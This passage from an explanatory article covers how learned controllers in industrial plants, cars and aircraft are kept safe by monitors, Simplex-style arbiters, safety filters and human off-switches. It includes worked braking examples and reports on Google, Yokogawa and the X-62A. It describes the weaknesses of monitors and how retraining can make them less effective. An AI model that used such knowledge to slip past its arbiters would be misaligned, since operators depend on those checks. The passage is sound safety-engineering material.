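Winther and Fredriksen think this is workable in many plants, if the plant changes state slowly enough for the handover. Showing that the old logic can recover the plant may be the hardest part. It earned its good record over years of running the plant continuously, mostly in normal conditions, but now it would take over only when something was already going wrong. If the vessel's cooling has failed, for example, old logic that can move only the cooling valve will do no better than the learned controller did.

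### What a safety case can claim

Adelard sets out three claims that a company could make for a learned component in a nuclear plant. The first is that the plant tolerates any failure of the component, because no possible output leads to a hazard. The second is that some outputs would be hazardous, but other equipment or a person prevents the hazard. The third is that the component adds some risk but removes a larger one, so that the total is as low as is reasonably practicable, which British regulators expect operators to show. A company may need different claims for different hazards in the same plant.

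To show that a plant tolerates any output from the AI, engineers usually have to limit the outputs by conventional means, such as a mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far. Adelard notes that a random number generator behind the same stop would be just as safe. The company therefore has to show separately that the AI is worth having.

The claim that AI removes a larger risk than it adds doesn't require a conventional system that can overrule the AI. The nuclear regulators' glove-box robot might be acceptable on this basis even if nothing could correct all its mistakes. But the company has to compare the two risks without a defensible number for one of them. That is easy when the robot's worst failure is minor, but it would be close to impossible for a learned controller that could cancel a reactor shutdown.

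If other equipment is to prevent the hazard, something has to detect that the AI is failing. Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | What it checks | In the pressure vessel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs are within the range the AI can handle | Whether temperatures and flows resemble those in training | The training data partly define the range, and engineers may be unable to write it down |
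| Health | The AI's internal state, for signs of uncertainty | Whether the network reports low confidence | The monitor depends on the network that it checks |
| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within safe bounds | Whether the cooling valve is open far enough for the current temperature | Nobody can list every wrong output, and tight bounds remove the benefit |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on environment monitors to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A health monitor is usually part of the AI or depends on its outputs, so it is hard to trust for the same reasons as the AI itself. Behaviour monitors therefore have to do most of the monitoring. They are also the closest to a conventional safety system, and Adelard's examples include an interlock on the valve positions in a cooling system.

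It is hard to decide where to set the bounds. An operator could restrict the AI to inputs it has handled correctly in testing, but a main attraction of AI is that it can handle inputs nobody has tried. Tight limits on its outputs have a similar drawback. As Winther and Fredriksen note, a monitor will discard an unusual command even when it is better than anything the conventional controller would have done. Suppose the learned controller has found that it can save energy by letting the vessel run five degrees warmer for part of each batch. If the monitor's limit is two degrees above the old target, the plant will run much as it did before, despite having paid for the AI.

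Monitoring the state of the plant instead of the AI's commands relaxes this limit, because the monitor can wait to see what an unusual command does, but waiting leaves less time to recover. Checking a proposal before carrying it out avoids some of this trade-off, and Adelard suggests testing planned actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant. Rosenthal's gate for the distillation column worked this way. An AI that proposes many bad plans can still be useful if the model reliably rejects them, but then safety depends on the model.

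### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

So far, the safety case has relied only on the conventional system. A learned system that could also shut the process down might strengthen that case, but we need to work out by how much. A *channel* is a complete path from sensor to shutdown, and a *demand* is an occasion when a shutdown is needed. If either channel can stop the process, an accident requires both to fail on the same demand.

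It is tempting to multiply the two failure probabilities. But that works only if the channels fail independently, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, call it well known that engineers can't assume this. Some demands are hard for any design. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives the formula from a model by Littlewood and Miller:

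$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the channels' average failure probabilities, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their failure probabilities on a particular demand. The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. Suppose one demand in ten is hard, and each channel fails on one in a hundred of the hard demands and none of the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in a thousand. Multiplying these averages gives one joint failure in a million demands, but the true figure is one in 100,000. Engineers seldom know the covariance.

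Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the problem by asking a different question about one of the channels. Channel A is complex, and its developers claim only that it is reliable. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect in Rushby's sense. Instead of estimating how often B fails, they estimate the probability $q_B$ that it is imperfect. A perfect B never fails, so both channels can fail only if B is imperfect:

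$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails, B imperfect}) \times P(\text{A fails, B imperfect})$$

Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail together with A, so the safe assumption is that it always does, which sets the conditional probability to 1. The remaining term does split into a product. B either has a flaw or doesn't before the demand arrives. If $p_A$ is already known, learning that B has a flaw doesn't change the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Therefore

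$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A\, q_B$$

If A fails on one demand in a thousand and there is one chance in a hundred that B is imperfect, both fail on at most $0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$ of demands, or one in 100,000. Testing a single complex channel to that level would take about 300,000 demands without a failure. With two channels, about 3,000 demands without a failure would support the figure for A, and analysis of B would have to support the one-in-a-hundred figure.

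The result assumes that a safe state exists and that either channel can reach it alone. It also assumes that $p_A$ was estimated from demands like those in service. The sensors and valves need a separate calculation, since a plugged pipe can cause a failure even if the program is flawless.

The proof also treats $p_A$ and $q_B$ as known, and in practice an assessor has only beliefs about them. Zhao and colleagues object that these beliefs will not be independent. If the assessor found that the engineers had misunderstood the reaction, for example, she should think worse of both channels. Suppose there is a probability $C$ of a shared misunderstanding so serious that both channels would always fail. The bound becomes

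$$P(\text{both fail}) \le C + (1 - C)\,p_A\,q_B$$

With $C = 0.0001$, the bound rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 9,000. Nearly all of it comes from the misunderstanding, so further work on either channel would reduce it very little.

Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to needless activation, where having two channels is a disadvantage. Either channel can stop the process alone, so the needless stops add up:

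$$r \le r_A + q'_B\, r_B$$

Here $r_A$ is A's rate of needless stops, $q'_B$ is the probability that B has a flaw that can cause them, and $r_B$ is B's rate if it has one. However good B is, it can't prevent A's needless stops, so a learned A that may request shutdowns adds all its false alarms to the total. Even a flawless B, such as a pressure switch working as designed, may stop the process when no accident was coming if its designers set the limit cautiously.

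The formula is hard to apply to a learned channel A because nobody can state $p_A$ with confidence. An assessor who gives A no credit must set $p_A$ to 1, and the bound becomes $q_B$, or one in a hundred. A safety case that relies on the conventional channel alone is therefore simpler, but it gives up the factor of a thousand that A might have contributed. To claim that factor, the developers would need evidence that A fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. This is a far lower reliability than critical software usually needs, and representative testing might support the claim if the network isn't changed afterwards.

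### When training makes the monitor less useful

The conventional controller can respond to every failure of the learned controller only if every failure affects something it measures. A car's monitor has to recognise hazards on the road, and it will miss some. Developers usually measure how many hazards it catches, then assume that a better learned controller with the same monitor makes the car safer.

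Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested that assumption in simulation. Their vehicle had a learned controller that drove and a separate safety monitor that detected hazardous situations and triggered emergency action. They found that further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective. A round of training could even make the vehicle as a whole less safe while making the controller's own behaviour safer.

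Suppose that, over some distance, the controller gets the car into 100 dangerous situations and the monitor prevents an accident in 95 of them, leaving five accidents. After more training, the controller gets the car into only 40 dangerous situations over the same distance, but the monitor prevents an accident in just 32. The controller is much safer than it was, but accidents have risen from five to eight.

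If training had only removed failures, the monitor's success rate might have fallen, because the easily detected failures had gone, but accidents could not have risen. At most five of the original failures would still have got past the monitor, so at least three of the eight accidents must come from failures that training introduced. This fits Adelard's warning that any update to a learned component should be expected to add some errors as well as remove others.

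Terrosi and colleagues call their work an initial exploration and used a simulated vehicle, so their results don't show how often this happens on real roads. But a single example refutes the assumption that a safer controller always makes a safer car. Littlewood and Rushby's bound doesn't help here because engineers already know that the car's monitor is imperfect, so $q_B$ is 1 and the bound equals the controller's failure rate. In the invented example, that bound falls from 100 to 40 while the accidents rise.

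The monitor's success rate therefore depends partly on the controller it was tested with, so developers need to measure it again after each retraining. They also need to count the accidents that remain, since either component's score can mislead on its own. The pressure switch is less exposed to this problem because it responds to high pressure whatever mistake caused it. A working switch will register an over-pressure however the controller was trained. Training could still produce a new failure in which the pressure rises too fast for the valves to act in time.

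## How does a system decide when to take control away?

A fallback controller is useful only if it takes over while recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. An arbiter therefore has to act before something goes wrong. If it steps in at the first sign of trouble, though, the learned controller will have little to do.

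The best-known way to decide when to take control away is the *Simplex architecture*, which builds on Sha's pairing of a complex program with a simple one. According to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, it was originally designed to let engineers upgrade control systems safely while they were running. It suits learned controllers, as it did untested upgrades, because safety doesn't depend on the new controller being right.

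### The Simplex architecture step by step

The arbiter needs a model that predicts how the equipment will respond to a command. It also needs a way to tell whether a state is in the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. At each decision, often many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
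2. The arbiter predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next decision.
3. If that state is in the recoverable set, the arbiter passes the command on.
4. If it isn't, the arbiter discards the command and sends the fallback's command instead.

The arbiter tests the next state rather than the current one because the fallback can no longer guarantee recovery once the car has left the recoverable set. The arbiter therefore has to block any command that would take the car out of that set.

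For a car on a straight road, engineers can write the recoverable set as a formula. For more complicated equipment, Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. The first is to work out the set in advance, which leaves little to compute in service. This may be impossible for equipment with many interacting parts, and the methods that do work often find a much smaller set than the true one. The second is for the arbiter to simulate the fallback at every decision. The state is recoverable if the simulated system stays within its limits and ends in a condition where it can remain safely, such as parked. Simulation handles changes in the surroundings better, but its predictions become less accurate the longer the simulated recovery lasts.

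The pressure switch on the reaction vessel is a crude version of the first approach. Its designers choose a pressure limit at which closing the feed and opening the cooling valve should still be enough to recover. The true recoverable set also depends on the temperature and the reaction rate, which the switch does not measure.

### Why the rule keeps the system safe

Let $x_k$ be the state at decision $k$, and let $F(x,u)$ be the state that follows $x$ under the command $u$. Let $R$ be the recoverable set and $b(x)$ the fallback's command in state $x$. Before the system enters service, engineers have to establish two facts:

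- No state in $R$ is unsafe.
- If the system is in $R$ and the fallback is in charge, the next state is also in $R$.

When the learned controller proposes $u_L$, the arbiter sends

$$u_k = \begin{cases} u_L & \text{if } F(x_k, u_L) \in R \\ b(x_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system is in $R$ when the arbiter makes a decision. If the arbiter passes the learned command, the next state is in $R$, because the arbiter has just checked that. If it sends the fallback's command, the next state is in $R$ by the second fact. So a system that starts in $R$ stays in $R$ for as long as it runs and, by the first fact, is never in an unsafe state.

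The proof includes no assumption about the learned controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof. The car monitor that Terrosi and colleagues simulated had no such guarantee. Even with such a proof, Hobbs and colleagues recommend having some confidence in the main controller too, because the proof's other assumptions may fail.

Those assumptions are demanding. The model $F$ has to match the real equipment, and the arbiter has to know the current state and finish its calculation on time. The surroundings also have to behave as the model predicts. If a lorry drops its load 25 m in front of a car doing 20 m/s, the car may immediately be outside the recoverable set, even though every earlier command correctly passed the test.

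A system can also be provably safe but useless. For example, if parked states are the only ones engineers can prove recoverable, the arbiter will reject every command to move the car.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle, and its fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s². A car braking at a rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2a)$, which is 33.3 m here. The state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away.

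The arbiter makes a decision every 0.1 s, and the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Over the next 0.1 s, the car would travel 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s, from which it would need another 34.0 m to stop. The command may therefore pass only if the gap is at least about 36.0 m. In general, a command $u$ held for a time $\Delta t$ may pass if

$$d \ge v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}u\,\Delta t^2 + \frac{(v + u\,\Delta t)^2}{2a}$$

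where $d$ is the current gap. The answer depends on the command as well as the state. At a gap of 35.5 m, the arbiter would block the acceleration but would let the car coast, which needs only 35.3 m.

The timing of an override also depends on how hard the engineers assume the car can brake. If they assume only 4 m/s² to allow for a wet road, the required gap rises to about 53 m, so the arbiter overrides the learned controller 17 m earlier. On a dry road, where the brakes achieve 6 m/s², an override at 50 m is earlier than necessary.

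Overestimating how hard the car can brake is the worse mistake. Suppose the engineers assume it can brake at 6 m/s², but the road allows only 4 m/s², and the arbiter lets the car accelerate when the obstacle is 36.0 m away. Even if the fallback takes over at the next decision, the car will hit the obstacle at about 11.7 m/s (42 km/h). A cautious assumption about braking therefore reduces missed interventions but causes more needless ones.

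### Safety filters and control barrier functions

Simplex allows only two outcomes, the learned command or the fallback's. A safety filter can also send something in between. Most filters use a margin that must not fall below zero. For the car, a suitable margin is the gap that would remain if it braked fully from now on:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The recoverable set is then all the states where $h \ge 0$. The gap shrinks at the rate $v$, and the speed changes at the rate $u$, so the margin changes at the rate

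$$\dot h = -v - \frac{v u}{a} = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{a}\right)$$

Under full braking, $u = -a$ and the margin stays constant. Under any gentler command it shrinks. The filter limits how fast it may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

The constant $\gamma$, in units of "per second", is the designer's choice. A large margin may shrink quickly, but as it approaches zero it may shrink only very slowly, so it never becomes negative. Substituting the expression for $\dot h$ gives a limit on the acceleration:

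$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

As long as $h$ is not negative, full braking satisfies this limit, so the filter always has at least one permitted command. A margin with this property is a *control barrier function*. The gap alone would not work as the margin because how fast it shrinks depends on the speed, not directly on the acceleration, so the condition would place no limit on $u$.

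The filter then sends the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller proposed. For a single command, it sends the learned command or the limit, whichever is lower. If the learned controller both steers and brakes, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at each decision.

The table gives the acceleration each method would apply at 20 m/s if the learned controller proposed +2 m/s². At a gap of 40 m, the margin is 6.67 m. With $\gamma = 1$, the acceleration limit is −4 m/s², so the filter replaces the learned command with fairly hard braking. With $\gamma = 5$, the limit is +4 m/s², and the learned command passes unchanged.

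| Gap | Simplex | Filter, $\gamma = 1$ | Filter, $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 50 m | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 40 m | +2 | −4 | +2 |
| 38 m | +2 | −4.6 | +1 |
| 35 m | −6 | −5.5 | −3.5 |

### Filtering compared with switching

A filter makes the smallest permitted change at each moment, but it may start making changes much earlier than a Simplex arbiter would. With $\gamma = 1$, it begins to reduce the acceleration once the gap falls below 60 m, whereas Simplex would wait until 36 m. Raising $\gamma$ delays the intervention, and at $\gamma = 10$ the filter first changes the command at about the same gap as Simplex. Designers of this car could not raise $\gamma$ much further, because the car makes a decision every 0.1 s and could then use up more than its whole margin between decisions.

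Suppose Simplex and the filter both start at a gap of 40 m, and the learned controller keeps proposing +2 m/s². Under Simplex, the car accelerates for another 0.2 s, then brakes as hard as it can. After 1.9 s of braking, it has slowed to 9 m/s, and the small remaining margin is enough for Simplex to accept the learned command. The car then accelerates for 0.1 s before full braking resumes. Under the filter with $\gamma = 1$, braking starts at 4 m/s², builds gradually to about 5.6 m/s², and eases off near the obstacle.

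Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of rapid change *chatter* and warn that it can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. In their simulation, which was much like the car example, the filters intervened more gradually than the switching methods and were slightly more cautious overall.

But filters are harder to build. The designer needs a margin that varies smoothly, a model in which the command has a proportional effect, and usually a faster computer. The equipment must also accept intermediate commands. A filter could adjust the vessel's cooling valve, but not a relay that cuts off the feed, because the relay can only be open or closed.

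A system with a filter still needs a fallback. If a gust or a modelling error pushes the system outside the recoverable set, there may be no command that satisfies the filter's condition. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases. Engineers can also test a simple backup's manoeuvre in advance, whereas a filter may send a combination of commands that nobody has tried.

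### Returning control and retraining

After an override, the arbiter needs a rule for giving control back. In an *unlatched* design, the learned controller regains control as soon as its command passes the test again, as in the car example. In a *latched* design, the fallback stays in charge until a further condition is met. Early versions of Simplex, for example, disabled the faulty controller until a person re-enabled it. Latching avoids chatter, the rapid switching of control back and forth, but if the fallback can only stop the vehicle, the journey can't be completed while the fallback is in charge.

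*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes two stricter conditions for returning control automatically. The first is that the learned controller can be simulated for several steps without triggering another override. The second is that the system is some distance inside the recoverable set.

In one simulation, an arbiter applies the second condition to a rover driving through a field of obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.2 m to stop. The arbiter adds 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for anything that sticks out between two sensor beams. At top speed, the arbiter therefore blocks any command that would leave less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle. It returns control to the learned controller only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five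 decisions at top speed, so the two controllers can't alternate at every step.

The two conditions affect only how often control switches and how much work the learned controller does. They don't affect safety, because the arbiter still checks every command after the learned controller regains control.

Returning control to the learned controller makes more sense if it is less likely to repeat its mistake. In Neural Simplex, the learned controller keeps proposing commands while the fallback drives the rover, but the rover doesn't execute them. The system simulates what each command would have done, penalises those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set, and retrains the learned controller on the results.

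Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the arbiter intervened in 456 of the runs. The fallback was in control for about 71,000 time steps, and the system updated the network once in each. They then tested the network without the arbiter from 1,000 starting points:

| Network | Runs that would have triggered an override | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
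| Before retraining | 100 | 865 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 872 |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 | 907 |
| After 71,000 updates | 8 | 970 |

Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less, presumably because few of them came from situations the network handled badly. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the figures show only how well the network learned one obstacle field. With 8 failures left in 1,000 runs, the rover would still need the arbiter.

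A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. A controller can't take back delivered insulin, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and 250 of the first 400 runs triggered an override. None of the remaining 9,600 did. However, the recoverable set, and therefore the proof of safety, covered only dangerously low blood sugar, because switching off the pump can't correct high blood sugar.

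The study also found that a safeguard can interfere with training. The researchers trained some networks for a simulated balancing task on the safe commands that replaced their bad ones. Others received a heavy penalty for each bad command, after which the run ended safely. In tests from 1,000 starting points, the networks trained on corrected commands proposed an unrecoverable command every time, while the penalised networks never did. A network whose mistakes are all corrected without penalty during training may never learn to manage without the safeguard.

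### A fallback that nobody has verified

Ordinary Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback works from every state in the recoverable set, which may be impractical for equipment with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that proof with a check on each plan the fallback produces, so the fallback could itself be a neural network.

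At every decision, the learned controller proposes one command, and the fallback adds a series of commands to follow it. The arbiter simulates the combined plan. If the plan keeps the system safe indefinitely, the arbiter stores it and carries out its first command, which is the learned controller's. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the arbiter carries out the next command in the last plan it stored.

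In the car example, the plan would be to accelerate for 0.1 s and then brake at 6 m/s² until the car stops. The plan passes if the gap is at least 36.0 m, the same threshold as under ordinary Simplex. If the fallback then produces nonsense at the next decision, the arbiter follows the braking plan it already has.

The proof of safety is again by induction, but on the stored plan rather than a set of states. The arbiter starts with a safe plan. At each decision, it either replaces that plan with another that passed the check or carries out the next step of the current one. The rest of a safe plan is still safe, so the arbiter always has one. Engineers therefore need to supply only one safe plan at the start, such as staying parked. For aircraft that can't stop, the researchers used a plan in which each flies in circles.

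This proof would also hold for an arbiter that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the arbiter will never intervene if the learned controller proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the arbiter accepts every safe plan. A fallback that fails to find an existing safe plan causes needless interventions but doesn't make the system unsafe.

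The researchers tested the method on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart, which they adapted for larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With the arbiter set to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet.

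With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The arbiter let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, so they could fly closer to their intended routes. With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, just above the 1,500-foot minimum. This narrow margin shows how little the arbiter intervened, but the simulated aircraft flew exactly as its model predicted. Designers would have to allow for real aircraft deviating from the model.

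### When control keeps changing hands

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, is a later version of the work and shows how a safe system can fail to do anything useful. Simulated robots started around a circle, and each had to reach the opposite side. An optimisation program took the place of the learned controller and steered the robots towards their targets, while the fallback steered them out of the circle.

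If any two robots were at risk of colliding, the arbiter switched every robot to the stored plan. They moved apart, regained permission to cross, met in the middle and switched again. The researchers compare this to a *livelock*, a computing fault in which programs keep reacting to one another without making progress. With 13 or more robots, none reached its target within the 200 time steps allowed.

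The remedy was to override fewer robots. When a plan fails the check, the arbiter switches one of the conflicting robots to its stored plan and checks again, adding others only if necessary. About 94% of the robots now reached their targets when there were 13, and 59% when there were 16. However, the arbiter may have to run its check several times per decision. If it runs out of time, it can always fall back on the full stored plan, but Sheikhi and colleagues say the method is a poor choice for systems where that happens often.

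These results also show the danger of relying on one successful run. In the original study's test with 12 robots, the arbiter rejected ten plans, and every robot still arrived. In the later experiments with 12 robots and the original rule, only about 8% of the robots arrived on average, although the settings may have differed.

### Making the switch less cautious

Some overrides happen because the proven recoverable set is smaller than the real one. Verification software has to account for every path the fallback might take, so it overestimates how far the system could stray. It then can't prove that every recoverable state is safe, and the arbiter has to treat the unproven ones as unsafe.

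Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these overrides by extending the set during operation. When the learned controller proposes a command that would leave the proven set, the software tries to prove that the fallback could also recover from the new state. If it succeeds, it adds that state and the states around it to the set. If it fails, it can look for a short series of commands that leads back to the proven set and add them to the fallback as a patch. The induction proof still holds after either change because the software verifies each addition before the arbiter uses it.

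In tests with a simulated car on models of the Formula 1 tracks at Spielberg and Silverstone, the first lap required many new proofs, but the number later fell to about 40 per lap. Over about seven and a half laps, small extensions led to 123 interventions by the fallback and 2,945 successful proofs, while extensions four times as large led to 268 interventions and 803 successful proofs. A larger extension covers more if its proof succeeds, but the proof fails more often.

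An ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and a new proof took less than a second. A car at 20 m/s travels 20 m in a second, so the researchers suggest letting the fallback take over while the proof runs in the background. Patching the fallback was much slower. Simulating ten laps took 4 hours for the Spielberg track and 18 hours for Silverstone, and the researchers recommend doing the patching in a simulator before the system enters service.

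The study is better evidence for the idea than for its use on a road. None of the controllers that the fallback overruled was a neural network. The model also let the car change speed instantly, so it left out the stopping distance that makes the decision hard for a real car.

A larger proven set can't remove necessary interventions. In another of the study's simulations, a controller kept pouring water into a pair of tanks at a constant rate. The set soon stopped growing, but the fallback had to keep closing the valve to prevent an overflow. Rosenthal's distillation column, with its target exactly at a safety limit, is similar. Changing the controller or the target would help more than trying to enlarge the set with another proof.

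### Sensor errors and wrong models

The car's 36.0 m threshold assumes perfect measurements and brakes that work instantly. Allowing for realistic errors raises it quickly:

| Allowance | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 m |
| The gap may be 2 m shorter than measured | 38.0 m |
| The speed may be 1 m/s higher than measured | 39.6 m |
| The brakes may take 0.5 s to respond | 46.1 m |
| All three | 52.2 m |

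The three allowances together add almost as much safety margin as assuming the car can brake at only 4 m/s². Each is reasonable, but if engineers add one for every possible error, the arbiter may rarely let the learned controller drive.

The general method is to predict every state that the errors allow, rather than a single state, and to pass a command only if all of them are recoverable. A filter can do the same by requiring its condition to hold for every disturbance in a given range. Mehmood and colleagues timed the extra computation on seven simulated robots. A laptop took about 1.5 milliseconds to compute all the possible future states with errors in the measured positions and speeds, and about 2 milliseconds with small random disturbances at every step.

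The range of possible states widens the further ahead the arbiter predicts, because a stored plan does not correct for errors along the way. A plan that takes longer to reach safety will therefore fail the check more often, even if it would usually have worked. This is a harder problem than computing time, which is not always an obstacle.

These methods also cover only the errors that engineers have allowed for. If mud on a sensor makes a 20 m gap read as 60 m, the arbiter will allow the car to accelerate, as it should if the gap were really 60 m. A learned controller that uses the same sensor may well try to accelerate. A better switching rule would not prevent this common-cause failure. A separate sensor for the arbiter might, and so might a learned arbiter, but the safety proof would then depend on a learned component.

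Hobbs and colleagues recommend monitoring the arbiter's own inputs, such as by checking that each sensor is still sending data and that its readings are plausible. If a check fails, the arbiter should not act on that information. In their example, an aircraft's navigation system has failed, and an automatic recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Disabling the arbiter is sensible if a pilot is flying, but if a learned controller is flying alone, it leaves that controller with no safeguard when the sensors are known to be faulty.

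## Who has the final say in systems now in service?

Google, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the US Air Force have all let learned controllers run real equipment. Their arbiters are mostly simpler than the ones researchers test in simulation, relying on fixed limits, an existing safety system and a person who can switch the controller off. Most of the published results come from the developers, who report energy saved or missions flown far more often than they report overrides.

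### Google's data-centre cooling

A data centre's servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a learned system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found that this took too much effort. By August 2018 a successor was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The learned system runs in the cloud and goes through these steps every five minutes:

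1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. It discards settings with a low confidence score and any that would break safety constraints defined by the operators.
4. From the rest, it sends the data centre the settings that should use the least energy.
5. The data centre's own control system checks them against a separate set of constraints before carrying them out.

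The local control system can therefore block anything the learned system proposes. Because its check runs on site, it could also catch a command corrupted by a fault in the cloud software. It might miss a command based on a reading from a faulty temperature sensor if its check used the same reading.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take priority over the AI's. The conventional rules that previously ran the cooling then take over gradually, to avoid sudden changes. The system also switches automatically to a "neutral state" if the AI breaks a constraint, though Gamble and Gao don't define that state. It presumably keeps some cooling running, because servers would soon overheat without it. Google has an advantage over many users of learned controllers because its fallback had already run the same equipment and, by Google's account, had run it efficiently.

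Google reports that the data centres used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling when the AI took direct control, and about 30% less after nine months. The comparison is with the data centres' past performance, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the gain.

The savings would probably have been larger without the safety limits. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and planned to widen the range later. The AI surprised one operator by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. A tight enough limit on water temperature would have prevented that saving.

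Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local system rejected a command or how often operators switched out of AI control. Their account dates from 2018, when the system had been in control for only months, so it is weak evidence of long-term reliability or of how Google cools its data centres now.

### Yokogawa's chemical plant

Yokogawa's learned controller has a longer published record. It runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant, formerly JSR's, now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, conference coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The plant's conventional controllers, including PID loops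 and advanced process control (which uses a model of the process to set the loops' targets), could not do this job.

The engineers trained the new controller by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. They then compared its choices with past operating data, including periods when problems occurred. For six months the controller only recommended valve settings, which operators reviewed and entered by hand. It took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran the column for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) called this the first time an AI had run a chemical plant autonomously for so long, although the controller ran only one part of one process.

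Fixed rules limit what the learned controller can do. The plant's existing alarms also stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block certain actions unless set conditions hold. Yokogawa says the control system works alongside separate emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. None of the published accounts describes a way for the learned controller to cancel a shutdown. An ENEOS manager told the conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The arrangement is much like the one for the pressure vessel.

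Operators can also stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for these two valves meant adjusting them by hand. The fallback is therefore a person, as Adelard expects for most uses of AI. That is workable because operators used to make an adjustment only every 15 minutes. It would be less workable if the process changed in seconds or if operators got out of practice.

The operators were not always sure when to use the off switch. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that during the 35 days several operators phoned a member of the production team to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over manually in that time, and the product met its specification. But if operators hesitate to use the switch, the absence of takeovers is weaker evidence that none was needed.

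After almost a year of testing, ENEOS formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) claimed that it used 40% less steam than manual control. That comparison shows the benefit of automating the job, but not how the AI would perform against a good conventional controller, since the plant had none for this task.

By the 2026 conference, the AI had run for more than four years without problems that ENEOS attributed to the model. One employee put its reliability at 100%, but four years of operation can't support a claim that strong. If failures occur at a constant rate, four years without one gives 95% confidence only that they happen less often than about once every 16 months. It would take about 34 years without a failure to support a rate of one dangerous failure in about eleven years, the limit in IEC 61511 for ordinary controls.

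It is also unclear how much of the record belongs to one version of the controller. Yokogawa cited the controller's continued use after modifications to the plant as evidence that it was robust. But the staff interview describes a new, more stable version that entered service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different shutdowns.

Yokogawa has since installed the same learning method at a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several learned controllers there were together running a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The engineers connected the controllers to the plant's control system to use its existing safety functions. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, and it needed fewer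 manual interventions. The companies were still evaluating the system when they announced these figures.

### AI pilots on the X-62A

An aircraft leaves much less time for a person to take over. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft and test experimental controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI agents flew it in 12 test flights against simulated opponents in December 2022. A safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong, according to DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran one of the two programmes involved.

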